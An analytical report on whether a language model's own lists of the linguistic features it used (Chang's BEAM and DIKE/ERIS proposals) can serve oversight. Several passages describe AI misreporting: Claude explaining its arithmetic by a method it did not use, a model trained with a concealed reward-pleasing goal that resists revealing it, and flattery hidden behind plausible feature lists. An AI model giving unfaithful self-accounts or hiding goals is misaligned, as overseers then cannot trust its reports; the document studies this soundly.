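# Asking a language model which linguistic features it used, and using its answers for oversight

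## What the proposal claims and the terms needed to judge it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. People can ask it to write in a chosen emotional or moral register and then ask how it achieved the effect. Edward Y. Chang, a computer scientist at Stanford University, did both in *Behavioral Emotion Analysis Model for Large Language Models* (2024). He had OpenAI's model GPT-4 rewrite poems by John Keats at seven levels of mood, then asked which linguistic features it had used at each level. For the "very sad" versions, GPT-4 listed bleak and sorrowful words, a heavy, despairing tone, imagery of darkened skies, and a focus on loss.

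Chang wants to use such lists for oversight. When the paper turns from emotions to ethics, he writes that a model "can output the linguistic features it utilizes to exhibit its behaviors", and that this allows "meta-level feedback". He doesn't define the phrase there, but the procedure he describes next suggests what he means. A model rewrites a collection of articles in harmful and harmless versions, identifies the linguistic features that distinguish them, and keeps the result as a set of rules for revising later text. Feedback from users then adjusts the rules. So people would correct the features and rules behind a behaviour, without having to catch each bad output separately.

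The proposal is attractive because one correction in plain words could cover many outputs. Whether it would work depends on what kind of statement "I used bleak words" is when a language model produces it.

### Where the poem and the answer come from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps. For a text of only three tokens, call them *a*, *b* and *c*, that comes to:

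$$P(a,b,c)=P(a)\times P(b\mid a)\times P(c\mid a,b)$$

The bar means "given". An instruction to write sadly works because its tokens are to the right of the bar. After "the sky was", it makes "dark" more likely and "blue" less likely.

The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adds to those numbers. One part of the layer, called attention, brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and another part transforms what is already there. The last layer's output gives the probabilities for the next token. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations. If anything like a plan or a mood guided the poem, a researcher would have to look for it in the activations.

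When Chang asked GPT-4 which features it had used, the model ran the same procedure again with the question added to the text. Sarkar (2024) makes this point about all such answers in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, describing the explanation as "simply another execution of the language model". GPT-4 had no written log of its choices to consult. It had learned from a vast amount of human writing, presumably including much about how sad poems work, so it could probably have produced a similar list for somebody else's poem.

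Sarkar goes further and concludes that these answers cannot reflect the mechanism at all. He reasons that a model cannot report information about its prediction process if it has no access to that information. But attention does reach back to activations at earlier positions, so some of what happened while the model wrote the poem is available, in principle, when it writes the answer. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested models made by his employer, Anthropic, and found that some of them do draw on earlier activations when someone asks whether they meant to write a particular word. He also calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent". Sarkar's conclusion therefore looks too strong as a general claim, though Lindsey's result is not a reason to trust a particular list.

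### What the terms mean

In this report, a *linguistic feature* is a property of a text that a reader could describe, such as word choice, tone, imagery, figurative language, or sentence structure. Researchers who study the insides of models, including Ferrando and colleagues, use "feature" to mean something different, a unit of information in the activations. Using the same word for both can cause the confusion at issue here. A *feature report* is a model's own list of the linguistic features it used to produce a text.

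Feature reports are one kind of *self-explanation*, which is any account a model gives in words of why or how it produced an output. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023) gives an early example, in which a model that judges a film review to be positive may also list the words that showed it, such as "fantastic" and "memorable". Chang's lists differ in that they concern text the model wrote rather than text it read.

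Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's *plausibility*, how convincing it is to people, from its *faithfulness*, how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. The two are easy to confuse. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about that reasoning, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

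A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the computation that produced it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how a Claude model adds 36 and 59. One path inside the model estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school. That method would also have given 95, but it wasn't the one Claude had used.

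Asking people whether a feature report seems right therefore cannot establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. A report can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that is supposed to highlight the words that mattered to a prediction, but instead highlights random nouns and verbs when the prediction is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because the highlighted punctuation would warn them off bad predictions, yet the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided. An editor might likewise find GPT-4's list of sad features useful without learning anything about GPT-4.

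In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) still describe self-explanations as highly plausible but "questionably faithful". They also doubt that the usual tests of faithfulness suit language models, partly because small changes in wording or punctuation can alter a model's answer regardless of the explanation it gave. It still seems sensible to follow Jacovi and Goldberg in treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task and kind of input.

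*Introspection* is narrower than faithfulness. Here it means a report about an internal state that the state itself causes, with no detour through the finished text or through general knowledge. This follows Lindsey, who sets four conditions:

- The report must be accurate.
- It must depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is right, but it may only be repeating its training.
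- The influence must stay inside the model. A model that reads over its own odd replies and infers that someone has tampered with it does not pass.
- The model must register the state as a state before putting it into words. If researchers stimulate the activations for "love" and the model finishes the sentence "I am thinking about" with "love", it may only have blurted out the likeliest word.

Lindsey admits that his experiments give only indirect evidence on the last condition. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts the same four conditions and shows one way to enforce the third, which is to change the activations without changing the visible text, so that the model cannot get the answer from the text.

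*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) defends a less strict, "lightweight" notion of introspection, in which a model may reason from its own prose. Its example concerns temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. The temperature affects the style of a passage, and the model infers from that style whether the temperature was high or low. This report counts as introspection under the lightweight notion because the setting helped cause it. It does not count on Lindsey's view, since an outsider with the same passage could have drawn the same conclusion. The stricter sense matters more for oversight, because a model that only reads its own text has no special evidence to offer.

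A model can also give a correct self-report without looking at either the state or the text. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) use "causal bypass" to mean a self-report that relies on signals correlated with its subject but causally unrelated to it. With the Keats poems, the obvious candidate for such a signal is the instruction. The words "very sad" were presumably still in the context when GPT-4 answered, and it could easily have produced a list of gloomy devices from them.

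### Three claims in one

The statement "the model can output the linguistic features it utilizes" contains at least three claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The *presence claim* is that the listed features are in the text. Anyone can check this without access to the model, by reading the poem and looking for the darkened skies. Readers can also measure some features, such as sentence length or the share of gloomy adjectives.

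The *effect claim* is that those features produce the emotion in readers. Testing it requires readers, since a poem full of darkened skies can leave people cold or make them laugh. *EmoBank* (2022), a collection of sentences with emotion ratings, records the emotion a writer expresses separately from the emotion a reader feels because the two can differ. There is decent evidence that features of this kind matter. Ullrich, Aryani and colleagues (2017), in *On the Relation between the General Affective Meaning and the Basic Sublexical*, collected usable ratings from 252 people on 57 German poems by Hans Magnus Enzensberger. The pleasantness and arousal of the individual words accounted for up to 50% of the variance in the emotional ratings. Adding the sounds of the words, and the way their emotional values rose and fell through the poem, brought the figure to between 43% and 70%, depending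 on the scale.

Those numbers are high, but they are correlations across one poet's work, none of it written by a language model, and they come from a procedure that picked the best predictors out of 55 candidates. The study also deliberately left out rhetorical devices and syntax, so it supports the "bleak words" on GPT-4's list better than anything about figurative language or sentence structure.

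The *cause claim* is that the listed features correspond to what inside the model led to the text. The word "utilizes" suggests this claim, which is by far the hardest of the three to check. Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". They found that the model had settled on candidate rhymes before it began the second line, and then wrote a line that would end in "rabbit". When they subtracted the "rabbit" concept from the activations, the new line ended in "habit". Suppose someone had asked for a feature report on the rabbit version, and the model had listed "animal imagery" and "a simile of hunger". Both features are in the text and may well amuse a reader, but the report would omit the rhyme, which is why the model chose "rabbit".

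### Which uses need which claim

Someone who wants to make a condolence letter less gloomy needs the presence and effect claims. If the letter contains the bleak adjectives the model names, and bleak adjectives do depress people, then removing them will help, however they got there. The same applies to a filter that screens text before publication. Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". That seems right when the user has only the explanation, but too strong for an editor who also has the letter and can check each item and ignore the wrong ones.

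An overseer who uses feature reports to detect a hidden motive needs the cause claim to hold, even when the model's training has given it reasons to leave things out. Suppose a model flatters users because its training rewarded flattery. Its report on a particular reply might list warm vocabulary and an encouraging tone, both present and effective, without mentioning the motive. Anthropic describes a similar case, in which researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude to pursue the concealed goal of pleasing the biases of the automatic scorers used in training. The model was reluctant to reveal the goal when asked directly, but the researchers found signs of it by examining the activations.

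### Correcting outputs and correcting features

Suppose a city's chatbot, asked about a homeless camp, replies that the residents "scurry" back under the bridge at dusk and have "infested" the park. A reviewer marks the reply as bad. This is *output-level feedback*, which doesn't identify what was wrong with the reply. It may also have been too long, too gloomy or badly informed about the park. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, describe the same problem in preference training, where a model learns from people's choices between two options that differ in many ways at once. A student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably did so for the small classes, not because Brown comes earlier in the alphabet. People make that inference without noticing, but a standard preference model treats both differences as equally plausible reasons.

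*Meta-level feedback* on the same reply would be "stop using disgust imagery for people". It names the fault and applies to replies about refugees or prisoners that no reviewer has seen yet. People can also look for this fault without asking the chatbot. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* (2020) treats moral disgust and vermin metaphors as measurable properties of language. It contrasts "scurry" with the neutral "hurry", and scores how close the terms for a group are to words such as "rats", "termites" and "cockroaches" in a numerical map of word meanings.

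Some methods fall in between. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had annotators mark the passages they liked or disliked in a reply and give their reasons, which attaches a feature to the complaint but keeps it tied to one text. Wojtowicz and colleagues come closer to Chang's idea. They showed people plain-language statements of what a preference model had inferred about them and let them edit the statements, and the edits could improve the model's predictions of their later choices. Unlike a feature report, their method pairs each phrase with a fitted direction in the numerical space the preference model works in, so changing the phrase changes the prediction. The words "darkened skies" in GPT-4's table have no such link to whatever produced the darkened skies.

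That missing connection matters for Chang's own argument. In a companion paper, *Integrating Emotional and Linguistic Models for Ethical Compliance in Large Language Models* (2024), he compares suppressing bad outputs to a game of "Whack-A-Mole" that never reaches the underlying behaviour. Feedback on features avoids this problem only if the features are closer to the source of the behaviour than the outputs are. If the chatbot's contempt for the homeless comes from something its report leaves out, banning disgust imagery will remove the vermin imagery but may leave the contempt in place, in a coolly worded paragraph about "clearing" the park of "non-compliant occupants". DIKE, the oversight module Chang describes in that paper, edits what the model writes and leaves the model's parameters alone, so the presence and effect claims are enough for it. To reach the underlying behaviour, Chang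 also needs the cause claim.

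## How a model is made to list the features it used

The claim that a model can name the features it uses rests mainly on two experiments with literary texts. Chang (2024), in *Modeling Emotions and Ethics with Large Language Models*, reports both, and they follow the same steps:

1. Pick a scale that runs from one emotion to its opposite, and name the levels along it.
2. Give the model a text and ask for a rewrite at each level.
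3. Ask the model which linguistic techniques it used at each level.
4. Put the answers in a table with one row per level.

The procedure uses only ordinary prompting. It doesn't require training the model or looking at its activations, so anyone with access to a chatbot could repeat it.

The idea came from *SocraSynth* (Chang, 2024), a system in which two language models argued opposite sides of a question and were told how "contentious" to be. The level began at 0.9, and the system divided it by 1.2 after each round so that the debate would end on friendlier terms. A table describes the tone, emphasis and language of GPT-4's arguments about gene editing at five levels. Its entries include "unacceptable risks" at 0.9, "transformative potential" at 0.3 and "groundbreaking advance" at 0.0.

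Those phrases differ in position as well as tone. GPT-4 opposed gene editing higher on the scale but recommended it at the bottom. The number was supposed to set only the tone of the debate, so this is a problem for anyone who hopes to adjust a text's style without changing its content.

### The emotion scales

To do the same with emotions, Chang needed scales that could play the part of contentiousness. His Behavioral Emotion Analysis Model, or BEAM, has seven. Each has a negative pole at −1.0, a positive pole at +1.0, a neutral state at 0 and four levels in between. In his companion paper on ethical compliance, Chang gives the scale for fear as follows:

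| −1.0 | −0.6 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terror | Fear | Apprehension | Calm | Boldness | Courage | Heroism |

The other six run from grief to ecstasy, distrust to admiration, recklessness to vigilance, rage to tranquility, loathing to enthusiasm, and distraction to amazement. Chang deliberately leaves out guilt and shame because he regards them as reactions to behaviour more than causes of it, and he thinks expressing them seldom breaks an ethical rule.

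BEAM borrows most of its emotions from the psychologist Robert Plutchik but pairs them differently. Plutchik's "wheel" arranges eight basic emotions in four opposed pairs: joy and sadness, anticipation and surprise, trust and disgust, anger and fear. The last two pairs are opposites in the behavior they prompt. For example, anger prompts attack and fear prompts retreat. But Chang argues that in linguistic terms, fear is the opposite of courage, anger of calmness, disgust of admiration and trust of distrust.

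He wants antonyms because he wants to move along a scale by arithmetic. In Chang's example, melancholy is despair multiplied by 0.3, and joy is the negation of despair. With despair at −1.0, that gives

$$0.3\times(-1.0)=-0.3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -1\times(-1.0)=+1.0$$

Plutchik's pairs don't allow this. Someone who grows less and less angry ends up calm, and doesn't come out on the other side afraid.

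The arithmetic looks more exact than the words it applies to. BEAM's table has no entry for despair, and it puts joy at +0.6 and ecstasy at +1.0. "Interest" and "anticipation" occupy +0.3 and +0.6 on two different scales, so a word and its number don't always identify an emotion. Chang points out that "not joyful" may mean neutral rather than sad, which is a problem for a scheme that reaches one pole by negating the other. He describes the numbers as approximate and open to calibration. It seems safest to treat them only as a ranking, with courage above boldness, because nobody has shown that courage is twice as much.

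*A Checks-and-Balances Framework for Context-Aware Ethical AI Alignment* (2025) still uses the scheme's seven scales and linear intensities, and it still uses antonyms to find an emotion's opposite.

### Keats and Dickinson

Chang's first experiment is the one with the Keats poems, though it also took in Emily Dickinson, with thirty poems by each. Four rows of GPT-4's answer, slightly shortened, show what a feature report looks like away from the "very sad" extreme:

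| Level | Vocabulary | Tone | Imagery | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very happy (1.0) | Joyful, vibrant | Enthusiastic, lively | Bright landscapes, summer waters | Celebration, beauty |
| Slightly happy (0.3) | Balanced, light, serene | Reflective, optimistic | Serene woods | Simple pleasures, mild yearning |
| Neutral (0) | Balanced, everyday | Even, reflective | Ordinary scenes | Contentment, simple living |
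| Slightly sad (−0.3) | Subdued, wistful | Melancholic, introspective | Wistful skies, quiet waters | Unfulfilled desires |

Chang finds it remarkable that GPT-4 listed imagery such as skies, trees, flowers and colours as well as word choice and syntax. The imagery column is the most informative, because a reader could check the poems for the images it lists, such as summer waters. Much of the rest only restates the instruction. Telling someone who asked for a very happy poem that its vocabulary was "joyful" and its tone "enthusiastic" doesn't explain how the model made it happy.

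The descriptions of neighbouring levels also overlap. GPT-4 described the tone as reflective at both the slightly happy and the neutral level, and used "reflective" again as an example of the slightly sad tone. The table has no column for metre, rhyme or line length, although the texts were poems and Keats and Dickinson differ greatly in those respects. A rewrite might easily have lost Dickinson's short lines at every level, and the table would not show it.

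The description of the experiment is also inconsistent about what GPT-4 did. One passage mentions six levels for all sixty poems. Another mentions seven levels for Keats alone, then refers to "these five emotional states". The text names the happy levels contentment, joy and elation, with contentment as the happiest, though most English speakers would rank elation above it. The table instead calls these levels "very happy", "happy" and "slightly happy". It also places happy and sad at ±0.7, while BEAM places them at ±0.6.

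This matters to anyone trying to repeat the work, since "contentment" and "very happy" are different instructions and would probably produce different poems. It would not matter much in a sketch of an idea, and Chang calls the work preliminary.

It is also unclear which texts the table describes. Sixty poems at six levels make 360 rewrites, and GPT-4's answer has a single row per level to cover all of them, or perhaps only the Keats ones. Chang doesn't say whether the rewrites were still in the model's context when he asked. If most weren't, GPT-4 could not have consulted them, and the table would be closer to general advice on writing happy and sad poetry.

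### Juliet on the balcony

In the second experiment, Chang had Gemini, Google's model, rewrite the balcony scene in *Romeo and Juliet* with Juliet's feelings at six levels: loathing, disgust, aversion, respect, admiration and veneration. These levels don't match any row of BEAM as printed in the companion paper, where the scale that includes disgust ends in enthusiasm, and admiration is the positive pole opposite distrust.

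Gemini's report is more specific than GPT-4's. For disgust it listed:

- negative words, such as "foul business"
- comparisons with sewers and stench
- similes that reinforce the revulsion
- short, choppy sentences
- implied gestures, such as recoiling from the window or covering the nose

For admiration, the model listed positive words such as "brilliance", comparisons with the stars, flattering similes, more varied sentences, and a Juliet who leans out of the window. A reader can count short sentences and similes, and so can check this list in a way that they can't check "joyful vocabulary".

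Gemini's answer does badly when checked. It gives "stars in all the heaven" as one example of the imagery of admiration, but those are Shakespeare's words, spoken by Romeo about Juliet in the original scene, so at most they show what Gemini left unchanged. As an example of a flattering simile, it quotes a line about "her" cheek, with the aside "well, not exactly bright", and says that the line emphasises *Romeo's* appeal. The line comes from Romeo's praise of Juliet in the play. Gemini also quotes almost the same words under aversion, as a simile that undermines the romance.

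The quotation may belong to the aversion version and have been put in the wrong row, or the admiring version may really have contained a backhanded compliment. Either way, the report is wrong about what the words do, so even its claim that the feature is present fails.

Two smaller details also cast doubt on Gemini's answers. Its full list calls the imagery of loathing "unpleasant" and that of disgust "revolting", while the paper's summary table has "disgusting" for loathing and "unpleasant" for disgust, so the stronger word goes with disgust in the list and with loathing in the table. Gemini's entry for aversion describes Juliet as "possibly rolling eyes", and "possibly" is a word a critic would use when interpreting someone else's scene. This wording is weak evidence of where the answer came from, but it fits a model that is reading the text and guessing at its effect better than one that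 is reporting a choice.

### The watercolours

Chang tried to validate the happiness table with pictures. He asked an image generator for watercolours of a lady in a garden. Each request specified a mood and included GPT-4's features for it. The six resulting paintings range from happiest to saddest, and he concluded that they "validate the accuracy of the emotional lexicons generated by GPT-4".

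It is hard to see how the paintings could have come out differently. The request was for a mood, and the features for the saddest level included "heartbroken" and "despairing". Either the mood or the features would probably have been enough to produce a gloomy picture. Chang shows no painting made from the mood alone, and he doesn't report asking viewers to put the six paintings in order without knowing the intended order.

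A more basic problem is that the generator worked from the features, not the poems. Suppose a schoolteacher who has never seen GPT-4's rewrites lists ways to make a scene look miserable, such as bare trees, low cloud and a bowed head. The generator would produce a miserable watercolour from her list too. By Chang's standard, that painting would confirm that her list accurately describes how GPT-4 rewrote Keats.

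The paintings can test only whether a description evokes a mood once a machine has turned it into an image. This is somewhat relevant to the effect claim, though it concerns watercolours rather than verse. It doesn't show whether the features are in the poems or guided the rewriting.

### Controls that would have helped

Chang does not report counts of the features GPT-4 listed, which would be an obvious way to check its answers. For example, if GPT-4 lists darkened skies as a feature it used at the saddest level, someone can count the dark skies at all seven levels and see whether they increase toward that level.

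A second model could also have described the same poems without knowing who wrote them or at what level. If Gemini had produced much the same table, GPT-4's table would not have been evidence that it had special knowledge of its own writing. Asking GPT-4 the same question twenty times would have been even easier, and would have helped because a feature that appears in only one of twenty answers is a weak basis for a rule.

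It would also help to ask the model for features without showing it a text, for example by asking how to make a poem very sad. Chang came close to this control in the companion paper, in a study that supplied material for his oversight module DIKE. He first asked GPT-4, without showing it any letters, which emotions go with different kinds of love letters, from despairing to joyful. It matched grief with the despairing letters and joy and elation with the joyful ones. GPT-4 then rewrote 54 letters in each register and named the main emotions in every rewrite. But the despairing versions often contained love, joy and happiness as well.

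Some of that love presumably survived from the originals, which were love letters, and GPT-4 did the naming both times. Still, the comparison shows that a model's general idea of how a register works can differ from its reading of actual texts in that register. A feature report could reflect either, and we can't tell which from the Keats table.

### Counting words

Counting is easy to try on a poem that Chang prints in full. GPT-4 rewrote Wordsworth's "To My Sister", a cheerful invitation to go for a walk, in two registers, despair and joyful affection. It kept the ten stanzas and changed mostly single words. In the despairing version, "dim" replaces "mild" and "colder" replaces "sweeter", though Chang describes the changes as running "from sweet to dim". Anyone with both versions can find even a trivial slip like this, which is the advantage of making claims about words on a page.

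Counting words also reveals features that a report might leave out. The despairing version uses "despair" four times, while Wordsworth's original doesn't use it. In the joyful version, words built on "joy" rise from two to seven. So one of GPT-4's main techniques was to name the requested emotion repeatedly. The despairing version only partly fits the Keats table, since it uses "bleak" and "gloom" twice each but never mentions a sky. One poem by a different author can't refute a table about Keats, but it shows how quickly a reader could test the table on the right texts.

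For hundreds of texts, researchers use a lexicon, a list that links words to emotions. The NRC Emotion Lexicon, named after the National Research Council of Canada, covers eight emotions along with positive and negative sentiment. A program measures the density of, say, fear in a text:

$$d_{\text{fear}}=\frac{\text{number of words linked to fear}}{\text{number of words in the text}}$$

It then compares the density before and after a rewrite. The method needs no account from the model that did the rewriting.

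*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used the lexicon on 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The students wrote the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT, then revised them in response to an expert's comments. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three models (gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and claude-haiku). The students' own revisions typically changed the density of each emotion by less than 5%. When the models made general revisions, positive words rose by 37–54%, words associated with trust by 17–53% and negative words by 24–38%.

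These are substantial changes, though the paper's introduction overstates them when it says the models roughly doubled both kinds of sentiment. They are also relative changes, so adding a few emotional words to an essay that had few to begin with can produce a large percentage increase.

The instructions asked for better essays, not more emotional ones, and this detail is important for feature reports. If models add emotional language whenever they revise, then some of the differences between Keats's original and GPT-4's very sad version might have appeared in any rewrite, whether or not the instruction asked for sadness. It is better to compare the very sad rewrite with the neutral one, since the model produced both.

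A lexicon has limits too. The despairing "To My Sister" contains the line "No joyful sounds shall pierce", and a program that counts single words would score "joyful" as joy. The lexicon's eight emotions are the same as those on Plutchik's wheel, so it could measure the fear half of BEAM's first scale, but it has no categories for courage, calmness or admiration. Someone would have to compile and test word lists for those before a count could cover the whole scale.

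Other measures can capture features that a lexicon misses. Abdulhai and colleagues also counted parts of speech, and found that the models' general revisions raised the share of adjectives by 57–90% and cut pronouns by 40–60%. Even when told to make only minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31–56%. Sentence length would be just as easy to measure, and would show whether Gemini's disgusted Juliet speaks in short, choppy sentences. Similes are harder to count because "like" and "as" have many other uses, so identifying them would probably require human readers.

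These counts can show that a report has left something out, but not that a feature mattered to the model or to a reader. Showing that takes an experiment in which the feature is changed and the result measured. The researchers did not ask their three models to list what they had changed. If they had, a list confined to vocabulary, tone, imagery and subject, like GPT-4's for Keats, would have omitted the loss of pronouns, even though much of the students' first-person voice disappeared with them.

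## How the listed features become ethical rules and corrections

Chang wanted more from GPT-4's lists than a description of some poems. His paper on BEAM ends with a procedure for turning such lists into rules of conduct, in five steps:

1. Administrators choose the vices they want to prevent and pair each one with a virtue, such as hatred with compassion.
2. The model rewrites a collection of articles to exhibit the vices and the virtues.
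3. The model compares the harmful articles with the harmless ones and lists the linguistic features that distinguish them. These features become the rules.
4. When the model writes something new, it checks the text against the rules and revises it, using the features of the virtue.
5. Users give feedback, and the model adjusts the rules.

Chang doesn't print any of the resulting rules, so this example is invented. Suppose an administrator pairs envy with contentment, and the model rewrites a magazine profile of a young novelist to express each one. In the envious version, she was "lucky enough" to meet the right editor, and every compliment ends in a complaint. The model writes two rules, one to check for success attributed to luck and one to check for compliments that turn into criticism. Later it drafts an article about a lottery winner and, following the first rule, removes every mention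 of luck. Users object, and the model adds an exception for success that really was due to luck.

One complaint has now improved a rule that covers thousands of articles. But Chang's fifth step doesn't specify whether users see the rules. Users who read the rule about luck and correct it are giving meta-level feedback. If they only complain about the lottery article, they are giving feedback on an output, and the model has to infer which rule was at fault.

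The model also writes the bad examples itself, so the rules describe harmful text as the model imagines it. When Gemini wrote a disgusted Juliet, for example, she talked of sewers and stench. Rules drawn from texts like that would catch crude contempt but could miss a columnist who regrets, in measured prose, that certain families ever came here. A filter works only if the listed features are common in harmful text and rare in harmless text. Someone would have to check this on harmful text written by people, but the procedure doesn't include that step.

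### The Wheel of Virtues

The vices come from Chang's Wheel of Virtues, a circle with twelve segments. Each segment has a virtue in the middle and a vice on either side, one with too much of some drive and one with too little. For example, courage lies between recklessness and cowardice, and self-respect between pride and insecurity. The idea that virtue is a mean between extremes goes back to Aristotle, although Chang says Dante's *Divine Comedy* inspired him.

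The wheel is based on a theory of why people do wrong. Chang treats an emotion as energy with a direction and a strength, and he thinks the context also affects whether an act is wrong. He sees pride, for example, as self-love that has become too strong. If emotions drive wrongdoing, changing the emotion should prevent it. In his companion paper, Chang supports this with several psychological theories, including Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore's theory that people use their current feelings as information when they make judgements and decisions.

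Those theories are about people, and it's a big leap to apply them to the tone of a text. Someone writing to defraud a pensioner will try to sound warm and trustworthy, and a landlord can politely turn away a tenant because of a foreign surname. The wheel includes deception, but successful deception sounds like honesty, so a model that relies on emotional tone has little evidence to use.

An administrator would also have trouble with the details. The wheel lists generosity and chastity as vices, opposite greed and lust. It pairs envy with contentment, whereas the five-step procedure pairs it with aspiration. Articles that express contentment would presumably differ a good deal from those that express aspiration, and the model would extract different rules from them.

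### From features to counts of emotions

Chang presented a later version of the system in *A Checks-and-Balances Framework for Context-Aware Ethical AI Alignment*, published in July 2025 in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Its structure is modeled on the branches of government. The language model is the executive and produces the text. DIKE, which Chang names after the Greek goddess of justice, is the legislature and sets the limits. ERIS, named after the goddess of discord, is the judiciary and interprets those limits in context.

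DIKE learns to recognise registers from texts that GPT-4 writes for the purpose. Chang calls the registers "behaviours" and arranges them on a scale with *L* levels. The companion paper sets out how Chang builds the classifier:

1. GPT-4 rewrites *N* documents at each of the *L* levels, which gives *N* × *L* texts.
2. GPT-4 names the top *M* emotions in every rewrite.
3. For each level, the system counts how often each emotion came up. The counts form a vector, a list of numbers that serves as the level's profile.
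4. DIKE compares the emotions in a new document with the profiles and assigns the document to the level it most resembles.

A small example with invented numbers shows how the last step can work. Suppose the rewrites at two of the levels produced these counts:

| Level | Despair | Sadness | Love | Joy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Despairing | 50 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Joyful | 2 | 8 | 52 | 50 |

GPT-4 finds despair, sadness and love in a new letter, but no joy, so the letter's own list is (1, 1, 1, 0). Cosine similarity is a common measure of how alike two such lists are, and equals 1 when they have the same proportions. For the despairing and the joyful profile it gives

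$$\frac{50+40+30}{\sqrt{50^2+40^2+30^2+10^2}\,\sqrt{3}}\approx 0.97 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{2+8+52}{\sqrt{2^2+8^2+52^2+50^2}\,\sqrt{3}}\approx 0.49$$

The letter therefore counts as despairing, even though it contains love.

An administrator then sets a guardrail, the range of levels to accept. In Chang's example, the guardrail runs from level 4 (neutral) to level 7 (the positive end) on a seven-level scale. A social media company could choose different ranges for different topics or countries. When a document falls outside the range, DIKE proposes a change to its emotions and ERIS contests the proposal. If they agree, the system rewrites the document accordingly; otherwise, the case goes to human moderators.

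This guardrail is hard to reconcile with the wheel, where the right position is in the middle and both ends are vices. It also gives strange results. A widow's letter of grief would be a violation, since Chang names despair alongside hate as an undesirable behaviour, while the warm letter to the pensioner would pass. ERIS reviews only what DIKE has flagged, so it can correct false alarms but wouldn't catch omissions like the pensioner's letter.

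The change from features to emotions also affects meta-level feedback. In the 2024 procedure the rules consisted of linguistic features, so a person could in principle delete a feature such as "success put down to luck". DIKE's profiles consist of emotions, so a person can move the guardrail from level 4 to level 3 but can't correct an entry for vermin metaphors or backhanded compliments, because the profiles have no such entries.

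### How DIKE and ERIS argue

Both debaters are language models, and Chang describes ERIS as essentially a duplicate of DIKE with an opposing stance. They break the decision into subtopics, make opening remarks, rebut each other over a series of rounds and then conclude. The debate follows SocraSynth's schedule for contentiousness, which starts at 90% and falls by a factor of 1.2 before each round of rebuttals. The rebuttals stop once it is below 10%. Round *n* therefore takes place only if

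$$\frac{90}{1.2^{\,n}}\ge 10$$

The levels are 75, 62.5, 52.1, 43.4, 36.2, 30.1, 25.1, 20.9, 17.4, 14.5, 12.1 and 10.1, which makes twelve rounds. The next level would be 8.4. The twelfth round only just qualifies, and a debate that started at 89% would have only eleven rounds.

The conference poster for *A Checks-and-Balances Framework for Context-Aware Ethical AI Alignment* has a different schedule, which multiplies the setting by 0.8 each time. Under that schedule, the debate would end after ten rounds, unless it reached a fixed maximum first.

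Both schedules make the debaters friendlier over time, whether or not either has made a good point. This matters because in SocraSynth the setting changed GPT-4's position on gene editing as well as its tone. An ERIS that begins by defending a user's free speech might likewise adopt DIKE's view because the setting has fallen, and the result would look like a considered agreement. The poster's version includes a step that weighs the strength of the arguments, which may help. One could test for this effect by keeping the setting at 90% throughout and counting how many decisions change.

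*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls supervising one model with another "alignment by proxy" and raises a more general objection to it. People now have to align two models, since they oversee the first only through the second. The objection isn't aimed at Chang, but it applies to him with some force because his two overseers are so alike. If GPT-4 doesn't recognise a local slur, a copy of GPT-4 probably won't either, whichever side it argues.

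### Immigrants and kisses

The poster works through two cases. In the first, someone writes that immigrants are "flooding into our country by the thousands every day, stealing jobs". The analysis identifies "flooding" and "stealing" as aggressive language and the emotions as fear, hate and pride. The correction changes fear to calm, hate to acceptance and pride to tolerance. In the rewritten text, the country is experiencing increased immigration, more than 500,000 people entered without documentation last year, and the influx "affects our job market in complex ways".

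The rewrite is much less inflammatory, but it also makes a different claim. The original writer thinks immigrants take other people's jobs, while an economist who thinks immigration creates jobs could agree with the new version. Chang gives ERIS the task of protecting free expression, which seems relevant here, but the example includes no objection from ERIS.

The changes of emotion don't follow BEAM closely either. Only one of the three corrections moves along one of Chang's scales, the one that includes both fear and calm. Hate and pride don't appear in BEAM, while acceptance is the midpoint between distrust and admiration, and tolerance is the midpoint between rage and tranquillity.

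The poster also reports that the rewrite scored 95% for maintaining factual accuracy and 87% for reducing emotional toxicity, but it gives no method for either figure. The 95% can't be a simple share of the claims preserved in the rewrite, because that would require at least twenty claims and the passage makes only a few.

In the other case, a text describes it as normal for men to greet friends and colleagues with a kiss on both cheeks. DIKE flags this as promoting "non-heteronormative behavior". ERIS adds the context that the user is in France, where *la bise* is a standard greeting, and the text is approved with a note about the custom.

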